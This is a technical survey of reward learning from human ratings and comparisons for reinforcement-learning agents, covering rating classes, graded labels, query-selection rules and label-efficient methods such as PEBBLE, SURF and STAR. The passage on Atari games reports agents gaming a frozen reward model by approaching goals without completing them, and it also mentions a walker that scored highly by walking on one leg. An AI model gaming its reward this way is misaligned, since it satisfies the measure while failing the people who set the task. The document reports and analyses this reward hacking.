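Someone who watches a robot try to grasp a box can also wait until the end and score the whole attempt. Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014), in *Active Reward Learning*, summarise each attempt in a few features o, and assume that the score is a smooth function of these features plus a normally distributed error:

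score = f(o) + error, with error variance β

They model f as a Gaussian process, as Bıyık and colleagues later did with comparisons. Scores make the mathematics easier because the posterior is still an exact Gaussian process and needs no Laplace approximation. For any attempt, the model gives an expected reward and a standard deviation. They train the policy on the expected reward.

Suppose f has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 before any ratings, β is 0.25, and one attempt receives a score of 2. The model then predicts a reward of 1.6 for an attempt with identical features, with a standard deviation of 0.45. For an attempt whose reward has a correlation of 0.5 with the first, it predicts 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.89. The robot requests a rating only if the standard deviation is large enough relative to the rater's own error, here √0.25 = 0.5. It might request one for the correlated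 attempt, but rating the identical one would add little information. Most attempts therefore need no rating. Daniel and colleagues also report that a reward learned for grasping a box could be used to learn to grasp a pestle.

The trajectories don't have to come from an agent in training. In *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016) learn a reward from recorded trajectories that an expert has scored, so existing logs will do. Their algorithm is related to least-squares regression. In the simplest version of that idea, the reward is a weighted sum of features, and the learner looks for the weights w that minimise

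Σ (score − w·Φ(τ))²

where Φ(τ) adds up the features over trajectory τ. The output is a reward function, which the researchers prove can lead to a near-optimal policy. *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories* (Burchfiel, 2016) reports that a similar method tolerates scoring errors and that its reward transfers to a new environment.

These methods use the scores directly as numbers, so a step from 1 to 2 counts as much as a step from 4 to 5, though the rater may not have meant the steps to be equal.

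### Rating classes

White, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, assume only that ratings fall into ordered classes, such as "bad", "neutral" and "good". A reward model predicts the return of each rated clip, and the method rescales these predictions so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. Call the rescaled prediction x. Boundaries B₀ = 0, B₁, …, Bₙ = 1 divide the range into n classes, numbered from 0, and the probability that the person chooses class i is

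Q(i) = exp(−k (x − Bᵢ)(x − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k (x − Bⱼ)(x − Bⱼ₊₁))

If x lies between the two boundaries of a class, one bracket is positive and the other negative, so the exponent is positive. The exponent is negative or zero for all other classes. The class that contains x therefore gets the highest probability, and a larger k raises that probability further.

With three classes, boundaries at 0.3 and 0.7, and k = 30, a clip at x = 0.65 is rated neutral with probability 0.740, good with probability 0.259 and bad with probability 0.0005. The loss is again cross-entropy, −ln Q for the class the person chose, which is 0.30 for neutral, 1.35 for good and 7.65 for bad.

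Some raters are more generous than others, so the method sets the boundaries from each set of labels. Suppose a person rates five clips bad, three neutral and two good. The method sorts the ten predictions from lowest to highest and puts B₁ halfway between the fifth and sixth, and B₂ halfway between the eighth and ninth. The boundaries move whenever the predictions change, so each class always contains the right number of clips. Training has to adjust the predictions so that each clip falls in the class the person gave it.

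Because of the rescaling, ratings of equally long clips also leave the same things undetermined as comparisons do. Adding a constant to every reward, or doubling every reward, doesn't change x, so only the boundaries preserve the person's absolute standard.

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, object that this loss imposes constraints that aren't in the ratings. It pulls all the clips in a middle class towards one point near the middle of that class. (Both papers describe the midpoint as the target for every class, but the formula pulls the lowest class towards 0 and the highest towards 1.) If the person's actual reward function puts every neutral clip at 0.6 and the midpoint is 0.5, that function doesn't minimise the loss even though all the ratings are correct, so training will favour a different one.

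Their method, R4, uses only the order of the classes. It draws one trajectory from each class, predicts their returns, ranks the predictions from 0 upwards, and compares the ranks with the ratings:

loss = (1/n) Σ (predicted rank − rating)²

If three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0 and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1, the loss is (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67, because the model puts the bad trajectory above the neutral one. Swapping these two would bring the loss to 0.

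Ordinary ranks jump from one whole number to the next, so they provide no useful gradient for training. R4 uses soft ranks, which change gradually with the predictions. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and the soft ranks in the paper's example are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5.

If the ranks are exact, a reward function has a loss of 0 if it orders the classes correctly, however it spaces the trajectories within a class, and a higher loss if it doesn't. The person's actual reward function is therefore a solution, as long as the ratings contain no mistakes and the reward model can represent it. Many other functions are solutions too, and the proof doesn't determine which one training will find.

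When some ratings are mistaken, R4 fits the average rating a trajectory would receive, which still puts trajectories in the right order unless the mistakes are systematic. Kharyal and colleagues tested this in a double-pendulum balancing task by moving some scripted ratings up or down one class. R4 did about as well with 80 per cent of its ratings moved as the older loss did with 10 per cent.

### What happened when people gave the ratings

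White and colleagues asked 20 people to spend half an hour giving ratings and half an hour giving comparisons, in random order. Seven people taught the simulated robot Cheetah to run, seven taught Swimmer to swim, and six taught Hopper to do a backflip. The participants gave 14.0 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, which makes about 420 ratings or 260 comparisons in half an hour. They saw more clips when comparing, about 17 a minute, because each comparison shows two clips.

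On Cheetah and Swimmer, agents trained on ratings scored about as well as those trained on comparisons, or better. Both methods produced backflips, and the researchers thought the best backflip from ratings looked closer to what they wanted. Participants found comparisons more demanding and discouraging, although they liked the two methods equally. The groups of participants were small, and a Cheetah agent trained on one person's ratings failed badly.

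These participants had only two rating classes, so each rating carried at most one bit, just like a strict choice between two clips. The study therefore supports the claim that ratings are faster, but it doesn't test whether ratings with more classes teach the agent more.

The evidence on the number of classes is weaker. One of the researchers rated Cheetah clips using two to eight classes, with three runs for each number, and three to seven classes worked better than two or eight. White and colleagues think people struggle to use many classes consistently. In tests with scripted ratings, more classes improved results for a simulated walker with 1,000 labels but worsened them for a four-legged robot with 2,000. Inconsistent rating can't explain that decline, because a program assigned the ratings by fixed rules. The researchers suspect the cause was the evenly spaced class boundaries they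 had given the program.

In the R4 study, eight people rated recorded clips from one or both of two tasks, moving the Reacher robot arm to a target and making Hopper move forward. They could choose their own scale and extend it if they saw something worse than their lowest class. They used between 4 and 12 classes, some of which contained only one clip. Participants rated 159 clips for Reacher and 115 for Hopper, and the researchers trained the reward models on a random 100 ratings per person and task. On Hopper, the resulting agents reached an average true return of 1,410 with R4 and 724 with the older loss. R4 also did significantly better on Reacher.

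The participants, most of whom had a background in computing, reported a low workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7. They made no comparisons, so the study can't show that ratings were easier than comparisons. The clips came from an agent trained on the true reward, so the fixed set already included good behaviour that an agent learning from scratch would have to discover.

Kharyal and colleagues also used scripted labels to test R4 against methods that learn from comparisons, including PEBBLE and SURF. With the same number of labels, R4 finished with significantly higher scores than all the other methods in four of six simulated tasks. The researchers point out that a person has to watch twice as many clips to give the same number of comparisons as ratings. But the scripted ratings were unusually detailed. The walking task started with 16 rating classes, so one rating could carry up to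 four bits of information.

### When a comparison is worth the second clip

Daniel and colleagues argued for scores by saying that people can convey more than one bit of information. They cite a review of psychological experiments in which people could reliably convey between 1.6 and 3.9 bits about a stimulus that varied in one dimension, such as size. But a detailed answer may be less useful than a simple one if its error is much larger.

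Suppose a person rates clips on a very fine scale, and each rating equals the clip's true value plus an error with variance v. If the person compares two clips by mentally rating each and picking the higher, the error in the difference has variance 2v. The choice also discards the size of the difference, which leaves 2/π, or 64 per cent, of the information when the clips are nearly equal. Under these assumptions, a given number of ratings provides about 1.6 times as much information for training a reward model as the same number of comparisons. At the speeds White and colleagues measured, ratings would provide about 2.5 times as much per minute. If the scale has only two classes, a rating also discards detail, and most of the remaining advantage of ratings comes from speed.

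Comparisons can still give more information per minute than ratings if people judge more accurately with both clips in view. In this model, the two methods give equal information per minute if seeing the clips together reduces the variance of the error in the difference by about 60 per cent, from 2v to 0.8v. That could easily happen if much of the error in ratings comes from uncertainty about the scale.

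The calculation also assumes that errors in different ratings are independent, so that they average out. If a rater's standards rise as the agent improves, the errors don't average out, and the reward model may score later behaviour lower than equally good earlier behaviour. Knox and Stone suspected in 2009 that trainers' standards rise, and the virtual dog experiment showed that people's judgement of an action depends on what came before it. Collecting more ratings won't remove this bias, but a rater comparing two clips applies the same standard to both.

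Pooling ratings from several people causes a similar problem. A 3 from someone who uses four rating classes means something different from a 3 from someone who uses twelve. Kharyal and colleagues avoided this by training a separate reward model for each person. Comparisons don't need a common scale, but they can't resolve disagreements about what good behaviour is.

Ratings can show that behaviour is bad in absolute terms, which comparisons can't do however accurate they are. If the agent is stuck and every clip is poor, a judge who only compares clips has no way to say that none is acceptable. A low rating also identifies behaviour to avoid, while the loser of a comparison may be excellent. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) uses low ratings in this way, adding a term to the policy's training that is meant to push it away from low-rated behaviour,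 most strongly from the lowest class.

### Comparisons with a strength

A graded comparison records how much better one clip is than another, so people still have a reference for their judgment. In 2021, Wilde and colleagues asked people to mark the strength of each preference on a scale. Kharyal and colleagues write that such labels have outperformed strict choices.

The cross-entropy loss can use graded labels without any change. Cao, Wong and Lin (2020), in *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the judge give any number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means no preference. If the label is 0.87 in favour of the first clip, the loss is lowest when the model predicts a probability of 0.87, which under the logistic formula means that the first clip's summed reward is 1.9 higher than the second's. With a strict choice, the loss keeps falling as the difference between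 the two sums grows, so no finite difference minimises it.

Cao and colleagues report higher rewards with graded labels than with fixed choices on simulated robots. However, the program that stood in for the judge calculated the strength of each preference from the better clip's reward alone. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, it gave a label of 0.95 to a pair of clips that scored 0.90 and 0.89, but only 0.60 to a pair that scored 0.20 and 0. Because the near-tie got the stronger label, the improvement is poor evidence that knowing the size of the difference helps.

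## Choosing which questions to ask

Early in training, the learner can learn from almost any pair of clips. Later, it can predict the answers to most random pairs, so asking about them wastes the person's time. Suppose a household robot is learning how fast someone wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second, and the person always picks the clip whose speed is closer to their ideal. Each answer shows whether the ideal is above or below the midpoint of the two speeds. Once the answers have narrowed the ideal to between 4.5 and 5.5, another answer helps only if the midpoint falls within that range, which happens for 19 per cent of random pairs. When the range is a tenth as wide, the figure is 2 per cent. If the robot chooses the pairs, it can put the midpoint in the middle of the range every time, so each answer halves the range.

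Halving works this well only if the person never makes mistakes. At the start, clips at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second split the range in half, but hardly anyone could tell them apart. Clips at 1 and 9 split it at the same point and would be easy for most people to compare. A selection rule therefore has to account for how reliably a person can answer, which some popular rules fail to do.

### Volume removal

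In their simulated driving work of 2017, Sadigh and colleagues chose queries by volume removal. Before the learner rescales the products in Bayes' rule, they add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the volume that the answer removes. The learner picks the query with the largest expected shortfall. If p is the probability that the person picks clip 1, averaged over all the candidates, that answer removes 1 − p and the opposite answer removes p, so

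expected volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

A comparison is expected to narrow down the possible reward functions most when each option has a predicted probability of 0.5 of being chosen. In a driving simulator, a method that selected comparisons this way found the right reward faster than methods that didn't choose their comparisons.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, pointed out that the formula gives the highest possible score to a pair of identical clips, although the answer can't provide any information. Every candidate predicts 0.5 for such a pair, so p is 0.5. They argue that volume removal works in practice only because the search for the best query usually gets stuck before it finds identical clips. The two clips it does find can still be very hard to tell apart.

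### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues instead choose the query with the greatest expected information gain:

information gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each candidate's prediction)

Here H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of a two-way choice in bits. It is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0 when the answer is certain. The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the learner knew the person's reward function. Some would remain because people waver when two clips are close in reward.

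Take two equally likely candidates and two possible queries:

| | Query A | Query B |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate 1: chance of picking clip 1 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Candidate 2: chance of picking clip 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected volume removed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learner's uncertainty (bits) | 1 | 1 |
| Person's uncertainty (bits) | 0.29 | 1 |
| Information gain (bits) | 0.71 | 0 |

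Volume removal gives the two queries the same score because it uses only the average prediction. Yet the answer to query A would almost identify the right candidate, while the person would answer query B at random. Information gain favours easy questions without an extra term for easiness, and it takes about as much computation as volume removal.

The 2017 ensemble disagreement method also avoids query B, but it uses the variance of the ensemble's predictions, which is only a rough measure of how much information an answer would give. Predictions of 0.6 and 0.4 have the same variance as predictions of 0.99 and 0.79, but an answer gives about 0.03 bits in the first case and 0.09 bits in the second.

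Bıyık and colleagues tested volume removal against information gain in a study with human participants. Fifteen people judged a simulated car and a simulated robot that tossed objects into baskets, and twelve judged the movements of a Fetch robot arm. For each task, participants answered 15 queries from each rule in shuffled order, without knowing which rule had produced them. They rated the information-gain queries as significantly easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer information-gain pairs that they couldn't tell apart, and significantly preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those 15 queries.

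An "about equal" button also helps. In Bıyık and colleagues' choice model, a person presses it 46 per cent of the time when two clips are equally good, so volume removal no longer gives identical clips the highest score. In simulations, the button improved volume removal, but information gain learned faster than volume removal with or without it.

### Asking about what changes the behaviour

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the reward equally, including uncertainty that makes no difference to what the agent does. Imagine a delivery robot with four equally likely reward functions. Three send it along the pavement and differ only in how they rate mud and gravel, neither of which is on its route. The fourth sends it across the grass. If the person makes no mistakes, a query that separates two of the pavement rewards from the other two candidates gives 1 bit, and a query that separates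 the grass reward from the other three gives 0.81 bits. A learner that maximises information gain would therefore choose the first query, although the second would settle which route to take.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide what matters. The designer supplies a function f(w, w′) that measures how well two reward functions agree, for example on the ranking of a set of trajectories. The learner then looks for the query after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most:

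score = Σ E[P(answer | w) P(answer | w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)]

The sum runs over the possible answers, and E averages over the candidates using their distribution before the answer, so the learner doesn't have to compute a new posterior for every query it considers. For the delivery robot, let f be 1 if two rewards lead to the same route and 0 otherwise. The mud-and-gravel query scores 0.75 and the grass query scores 1, so the robot asks about the grass.

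An earlier rule from 2020, maximum regret, also focuses on behaviour. The learner looks for two plausible reward functions where the best trajectory under each scores badly under the other, and shows the person those two trajectories. This requires working out the best trajectory for every reward function it considers, which is often too slow. *Targeted Active Learning for Probabilistic Models* (2022) makes the related point that, in machine learning generally, the query with the greatest information gain isn't always the one that most reduces prediction error.

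Ellis and colleagues' rule beat information gain in three tests, in which a program answered all the queries and agreed with the true reward about 95 per cent of the time. In the first test, the learner learned from comparisons of how one model of robot arm moved when feeding a patient, then had to judge the movements of another model. In the second, it learned to judge writing from comments in a Reddit forum about pets, then applied this to a forum about philosophy. The third used artificial data. All three tests moved the reward to a new setting, which their rule could take into account and information gain could not. The tests don't show how large the advantage would be if the agent stayed in the setting where it had learned, or whether people would find the questions easy.

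Both rules choose each query without planning for later ones, so it is also unclear how close either comes to the best possible sequence of queries. Bıyık and colleagues gave a proof in 2019 that information gain comes close, but Ellis and colleagues, including Bıyık, report that no such guarantee is known.

### When the policy keeps changing

These rules assume that the goal is an accurate reward for a fixed range of behaviour. But an agent's behaviour changes during training, so a query that improves the reward model overall may concern behaviour that the agent no longer produces.

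Hu, Li and colleagues found this problem in PEBBLE, a widely used method that stores and reuses the agent's past experience (*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). They trained an agent to cross a square to a goal with only eight scripted labels. Both random selection and ensemble disagreement often picked clips from places that the current policy no longer visited. Picking recent clips worked much better. The 2017 method of Christiano and colleagues largely avoids the problem because it takes clips from the current policy, but it needs far more simulated experience.

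The remedy takes little programming. PEBBLE chose its clips from the latest 100 trajectories, and Hu and colleagues reduced this to 10 for most tasks. They then picked at random among the recent clips, with one reward model in place of an ensemble of three. This change alone clearly improved the results on three walking and running tasks. Their full method, QPA, also trains the policy more often on recent experience and cuts extra training examples out of each labelled pair. It reached these average scores over five runs:

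| Task | Scripted labels | PEBBLE | QPA | Agent trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker, walking | 100 | 389 | 803 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% success | 84% success | 100% success |

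The gap for the walker is large, but the gap for the four-legged robot could easily be chance, because both methods' scores had a standard deviation of about 300. The humanoid failed under both methods with 5,000 labels, so good selection did not make up for too few labels.

Hu and colleagues got worse results when they took 20 or 50 per cent of the queries from the agent's whole history, even though older clips cover a wider range of behaviour. That makes sense if the aim is to improve this particular agent. But a reward model trained mostly on recent behaviour may be less useful for training a new agent. McKinney and colleagues found this with Cheetah, where the practised agent produced few clips of clumsy running.

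Narrow selection can also harm the agent in training. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which selects clips that the current policy is likely to produce. The researchers found that using this selection method alone can make the reward model fit the early labels too closely, so the agent overestimates how well some behaviour will turn out. PoLiCER therefore resets both the reward model and the network that predicts future returns, and uses that network's outputs to decide when. It outperformed earlier methods on a range of walking and robot-arm tasks.

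### Changing the scene

Sometimes no pair of clips from the available environment would be informative. If every road between a robot and its customer is asphalt, comparing routes can't reveal whether the customer minds the robot driving over grass. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) therefore lets the learner redesign the scene as well as choose the clips. The learner can change the wind in a landing game, the positions of objects on a table, or the surfaces of roads.

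In each scene it tries, the learner draws a varied set of reward weights from its posterior and computes the best trajectory for each. It then finds the pair of trajectories with the greatest information gain. An outer search chooses the next scene based on the scores of those already tried. The learner then shows the person the best pair from the highest-scoring scene.

With scripted answers, CRED's learned rewards reached a correlation of over 0.95 with the true ones within 4 queries in the landing game and 10 in the table task. On the road task, the correlation ended at 0.91. Choosing scenes deliberately usually worked better than choosing them at random, except on the road task, where random movements in random scenes did just as well.

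Tung and colleagues also had 25 people answer six queries per task. The researchers told them what to prefer, such as keeping the robot arm away from electronics, so the true reward was known. On the road task, the median correlation was 0.78 with CRED, 0.57 with random movements in random scenes, and 0.38 with queries based on the learner's current best guess. On the table task, the figures were 0.97, 0.75 and 0.51, but the difference between CRED and random movements in random scenes wasn't statistically significant. People also found CRED's queries easier to answer, which matters because random movements can be hard to interpret even when they are informative in theory. CRED needs a simulator that can change the scene, and a lot of computation to search through scenes and trajectories together.

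### When random questions do as well or better

The benefit of selecting queries varies widely by task. In experiments from 2012, selection cut the number of queries for mountain car more than tenfold but made little difference for acrobot. In experiments from 2017, selecting queries by ensemble disagreement made the results worse on some tasks. Hu and colleagues' explanation doesn't apply there, because the clips already came from the current policy. The ensemble's crude estimate of uncertainty is a more likely cause.

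Selecting queries helps most when informative pairs are rare and the reward has only a few parameters, so that the learner can keep an accurate posterior. It also depends on a correct model of the judge. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds that volume removal and similar methods are highly vulnerable to wrong answers unless the designer adds some protection. In the speed example, suppose the person's ideal is 4, but they give the wrong answer to a query with its midpoint at 5. A robot that trusts every answer will now search only between 5 and 10. The person will keep choosing the slower clip, and the robot will settle just above 5 without asking a question that would expose the mistake. Random pairs would soon include one with its midpoint between 4 and 5, and the answer would contradict the earlier one. A choice model that allows for errors lets the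 robot recover, but recovery takes more queries.

A good rule for choosing queries can also fail because the search misses the best query. Bıyık and Sadigh tested volume removal on five simulated tasks in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018). It did poorly on two, a lunar lander and the basket-tossing robot, when the learner searched freely for each query. They suspect the search got stuck on poor queries.

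### Waiting for the next question

Bıyık and Sadigh also measured how long the computer took to prepare a query. Choosing one query at a time took between 79 and 189 seconds on average, depending on the task. Someone answering 150 queries about the simulated car would spend 3.3 hours waiting. Choosing ten queries together took 4 to 6 seconds per query, which would cut the wait for the same 150 queries to about 14 minutes. Part of the speedup came from choosing among 500,000 pairs prepared in advance.

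The ten highest-scoring pairs are often nearly the same question, so a batch also needs variety. The most successful method took the 200 highest-scoring pairs and repeatedly dropped the lower-scoring of the two most similar pairs until ten were left. On artificial data, these batches needed more labels than pairs chosen one at a time but fewer than random pairs. When ten people used the method to teach their own preferences, the researchers judged the simulated car's steering safe and sensible after about 70 labels, and the tossing robot's behaviour reasonable after about 100.

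Queries also differ in how long people take to answer them. Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Labels*, propose maximising the bits gained per second of a person's time. They timed crowd workers who judged whether words were positive or negative, then simulated how many answers a program would need to classify words with 75 per cent accuracy. Labelling one word took 4.4 seconds and the program needed 1,310 answers, or about 95 minutes. Ranking four words took 17.3 seconds and the program needed 191 answers, or 55 minutes. Picking the most positive or most negative of four words and labelling it was the quickest method at 51 minutes, although it needed more answers than ranking did (468, at 6.5 seconds each).

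A learner can also use information gain to decide when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from each query's information gain and stop when the result is negative for every query. If the cost is 0.1 bits, for example, the robot stops once it expects to learn less than that from any further answer. The designer has to set the cost by deciding how many bits a person's time is worth.

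## Getting more learning out of each label

A strict choice between two clips gives the learner at most one bit of information, however well it chooses the question. An agent that learns a backflip from 50 such answers must get most of its knowledge elsewhere. It can learn from its own unlabelled experience, recordings of people, earlier tasks, or a network already trained on a huge number of videos. None of these sources adds to the label count, but some are expensive.

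### Exploring before the first question

In the 2017 method, the first clips show an agent moving more or less at random, and comparing two ways of twitching on the floor teaches the reward model very little. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, let the agent explore by itself first. For 10,000 time steps it earns an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

r(s) = log ‖s − sₖ‖

Here sₖ is the k-th nearest neighbour of s among the states the agent has already visited. The agent gets more reward for states that are less like earlier ones. When the person starts answering, the clips show more varied and more coherent movement.

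PEBBLE also makes better use of old experience. The algorithms in the 2017 experiments learn from fresh experience and then discard it. PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), which stores every step in memory and learns from it many times. However, the stored rewards go out of date when the reward model changes. For example, the reward model might first give a crawling step 0.8 and then, after another hundred labels, −0.2. An agent that still trains on the 0.8 will keep learning to crawl, so PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every stored step each time the reward model changes. On a simulated four-legged robot, this relabelling improved the results considerably, and exploring first improved them further.

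On three walking and running tasks, PEBBLE with 1,400 scripted labels per task matched SAC trained on the true reward. Lee and colleagues also rebuilt the 2017 method with a newer learning algorithm, but even with up to 2,100 labels it did worse than the same algorithm trained on the true reward. PEBBLE also matched SAC on six tasks from Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks, but with budgets of 2,500 to 50,000 scripted labels. At the 8.7 comparisons a minute that White and colleagues measured, a person would need 96 hours to make 50,000.

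The experiments with human labels used far fewer labels. The researchers taught a cart to swing a pole with 50 labels, Hopper to do a backflip with 50, and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. They judged one-second clips and spent at most an hour on each behaviour. A two-legged walker trained on the benchmark's reward had earned the maximum score by walking on one leg. With another 200 labels, the researchers taught a walker to use both.

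The backflip took 900 human labels in 2017 and only 50 in the later work. This is a fairer comparison than most, because researchers supplied the labels both times and judged the result by eye. But neither group reports looking for the smallest number that works, so part of the eighteenfold difference may be labels that the 2017 agent didn't need. The gap between 50 human labels and 1,400 scripted ones exists because a recognisable flip is a much lower standard than the score of an agent that trains on the true reward.

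### Labels that the reward model supplies

The agent's memory holds a very large number of clip pairs that nobody has judged. *SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds some of them to PEBBLE's training data. If the reward model gives one clip in an unjudged pair a probability above 0.99 (0.999 on some tasks) of being preferred, SURF treats that prediction as a label. Under the logistic formula, a probability of 0.99 means that the two clips' reward sums differ by about 4.6.

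Such a pseudo-label adds no new information about what the person wants. The gradient it produces on each reward sum is also at most 0.01 in size, because the model already gives the label a probability of at least 0.99. SURF compensates by using many pseudo-labels. It draws four unlabelled pairs for every labelled one, then drops those with uncertain predictions. This makes the model's predictions more confident for behaviour that the person has never judged.

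SURF's other technique cuts a shorter piece out of each clip in a pair and keeps the label. The two pieces are the same length but can start at different points. Someone who prefers a second of running to a second of stumbling would probably also prefer most shorter pieces of the running. This assumption fails if the cut removes the single moment that decided the preference, such as the landing of a backflip.

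With 400 scripted labels, SURF learned to open a window as reliably as an agent trained on the true reward. Park and colleagues compare this with the 2,500 labels PEBBLE had used for the same task. PEBBLE failed with 400 labels but may not need all 2,500, which was the smallest budget Lee and colleagues listed for any Meta-World task, so the true saving may be less than sixfold. On the two-legged walker, pseudo-labels and cropping each helped, and SURF's advantage over PEBBLE was greatest with 50 or 100 labels.

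But if the reward model is confidently wrong, its pseudo-labels repeat the error. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested SURF with ten labels on recorded behaviour of Hopper. SURF scored 9 and 66 on two sets of recordings, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same ten labels scored 37 and 89.

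### Limiting overconfidence

A reward model with few labels can become overconfident even without pseudo-labels, because training on strict choices keeps widening the gap between the two reward sums. In 2025, Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR*, softened the labels to stop this. The preferred clip counts as 1 − ε and the other as ε, and the loss is then lowest when

R₁ − R₂ = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

For ε = 0.1, the best gap is 2.2. The 2017 allowance for random answers does not limit the gap. The best ε was larger for tasks with few labels than for tasks with many.

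Algorithms like SAC estimate how much reward will follow each action, and their estimates tend to be too high for actions the agent has never tried. To counter this, STAR also keeps a second, more conservative estimate that uses only actions in the agent's memory, and it penalises the policy for departing from the actions that score highest on that estimate. On a running task, STAR overestimated future reward by 7 per cent and SURF by 32 per cent. With 100 scripted labels on that task, the agent scored 714 with both softened labels and the conservative estimate, 580 with softened labels alone, 609 with the conservative estimate alone and 492 with neither.

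Across six simulated tasks with 100 to 4,000 scripted labels each, STAR averaged 94 per cent of the score of an agent trained on the true reward. PEBBLE averaged 53 per cent and SURF 43 per cent, so SURF's advantage over PEBBLE did not appear in these tests. STAR needs no outside data. It uses PEBBLE's unlabelled exploration and adds the two restraints.

Bai and colleagues also taught simulated robots four behaviours, including a low march, a high jump and Hopper's backflip, using 50 human labels for each. But PEBBLE had learned a backflip from 50 human labels four years earlier, so these demonstrations don't show whether STAR's advantage with scripted labels extends to human labels.

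### Planning towards the unknown

An agent can also learn from unlabelled experience how its surroundings respond to its actions, and use this to compare plans before carrying one out. Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, combine such planning with a reward model that starts from nothing. UBP2 keeps ensembles for the reward, for the movement of the robot and objects, and for the long-term value of each action. It scores a plan of H steps by

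Σ γᵗ (r + λᵣuᵣ + λ_d u_d) + γᴴ (q + λ_q u_q)

The first term in each bracket is the ensemble's average prediction, where r is the reward of a step and q is the value of what follows the plan. The u terms measure uncertainty about reward, movement and value, and the λs are their weights. Because uncertainty raises the score, the agent prefers the less familiar of two equally promising plans, and the person then sees clips of behaviour that the models can't yet predict.

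At every time step, the planner samples 512 sequences of 7 or 11 actions and refines the best of them over six rounds. The robot carries out only the first action before planning again. Once the label budget runs out, the robot switches to an ordinary policy trained alongside the planner.

Nabail and colleagues compared UBP2 with a planner that ignores uncertainty, and with RUNE, which rewards the agent for uncertainty about the reward but doesn't plan. The table gives success rates for six of their ten Meta-World tasks, with the same number of scripted labels for every method:

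| Task | Scripted labels | UBP2 | Planning without uncertainty | RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 98% | 96% | 92% |
| Close a window | 500 | 93% | 75% | 85% |
| Open a door | 2,000 | 71% | 62% | 42% |
| Sweep a puck into a hole | 5,000 | 36% | 1% | 36% |
| Open a drawer | 5,000 | 78% | 44% | 36% |
| Hammer a nail | 10,000 | 30% | 15% | 5% |

These rates are averages over a whole training run of a million steps, so an agent that starts succeeding late gets a low rate. They show that UBP2 learns sooner from the same number of labels, but they don't show that it needs fewer labels.

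UBP2 averaged 76 per cent over the ten tasks, compared with 63 per cent for the planner that ignores uncertainty. Its average fell to 70 per cent without the bonus for uncertainty about movement, which requires no labels, and to 69 per cent without the rule for choosing which clips to show the judge. Removing the bonus for uncertainty about the reward lowered it by less than one point. UBP2 takes a lot of computing time because the robot has to evaluate hundreds of plans for every action. On a running task with camera images as input, it scored lower than methods that don't plan.

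### Starting from recorded play

An agent doesn't always find the behaviour that matters by exploring. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to get past ladders, ropes and a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. If the agent never reaches the key, the judge never sees a clip worth rewarding. Ibarz and colleagues (2018) therefore gave the agent recordings of people playing. The agent learned to imitate the recordings before it started practising, and kept them in its memory throughout training. The recordings can also provide labels without asking the judge more questions, assuming that a clip of a person playing is better than a clip of the untrained agent.

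They tested this on nine Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Qbert and Seaquest. The main experiments used up to 6,800 scripted labels per game. Recordings and labels together beat imitation alone in seven of the nine games, and in two the agent outperformed people. Adding recordings to the labels made the clearest difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Qbert, where an agent has trouble finding the right sequence of actions by chance.

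Three of those four games were also the ones in which new agents exploited a frozen reward model. In Hero, the agent kept shooting at a spider and narrowly missing. In Montezuma's Revenge, it repeatedly moved towards the key without picking it up, and in Private Eye it kept looking left and right. In each case, the reward model seems to have given so much reward for a step towards success that the agent had no incentive to finish. Recordings did not prevent this. They show how to reach the key, but a reward model must also be trained on clips of an agent that keeps failing to take it, and nobody was labelling such clips while the model was frozen.

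Recorded play is easy to collect for games that people can already play, but Lee and colleagues argue that demonstrations are hard to obtain in general.

### Labels from earlier tasks

Labels used to teach a robot arm to open a door should also help it learn to open a drawer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), Hejna and Sadigh trained a reward model on labels from a family of earlier tasks, using meta-learning to find starting weights that could fit a new task after a few updates. On Meta-World, this cut the number of labels needed for the new task by a factor of 20. They also tried the method on a real robot arm.

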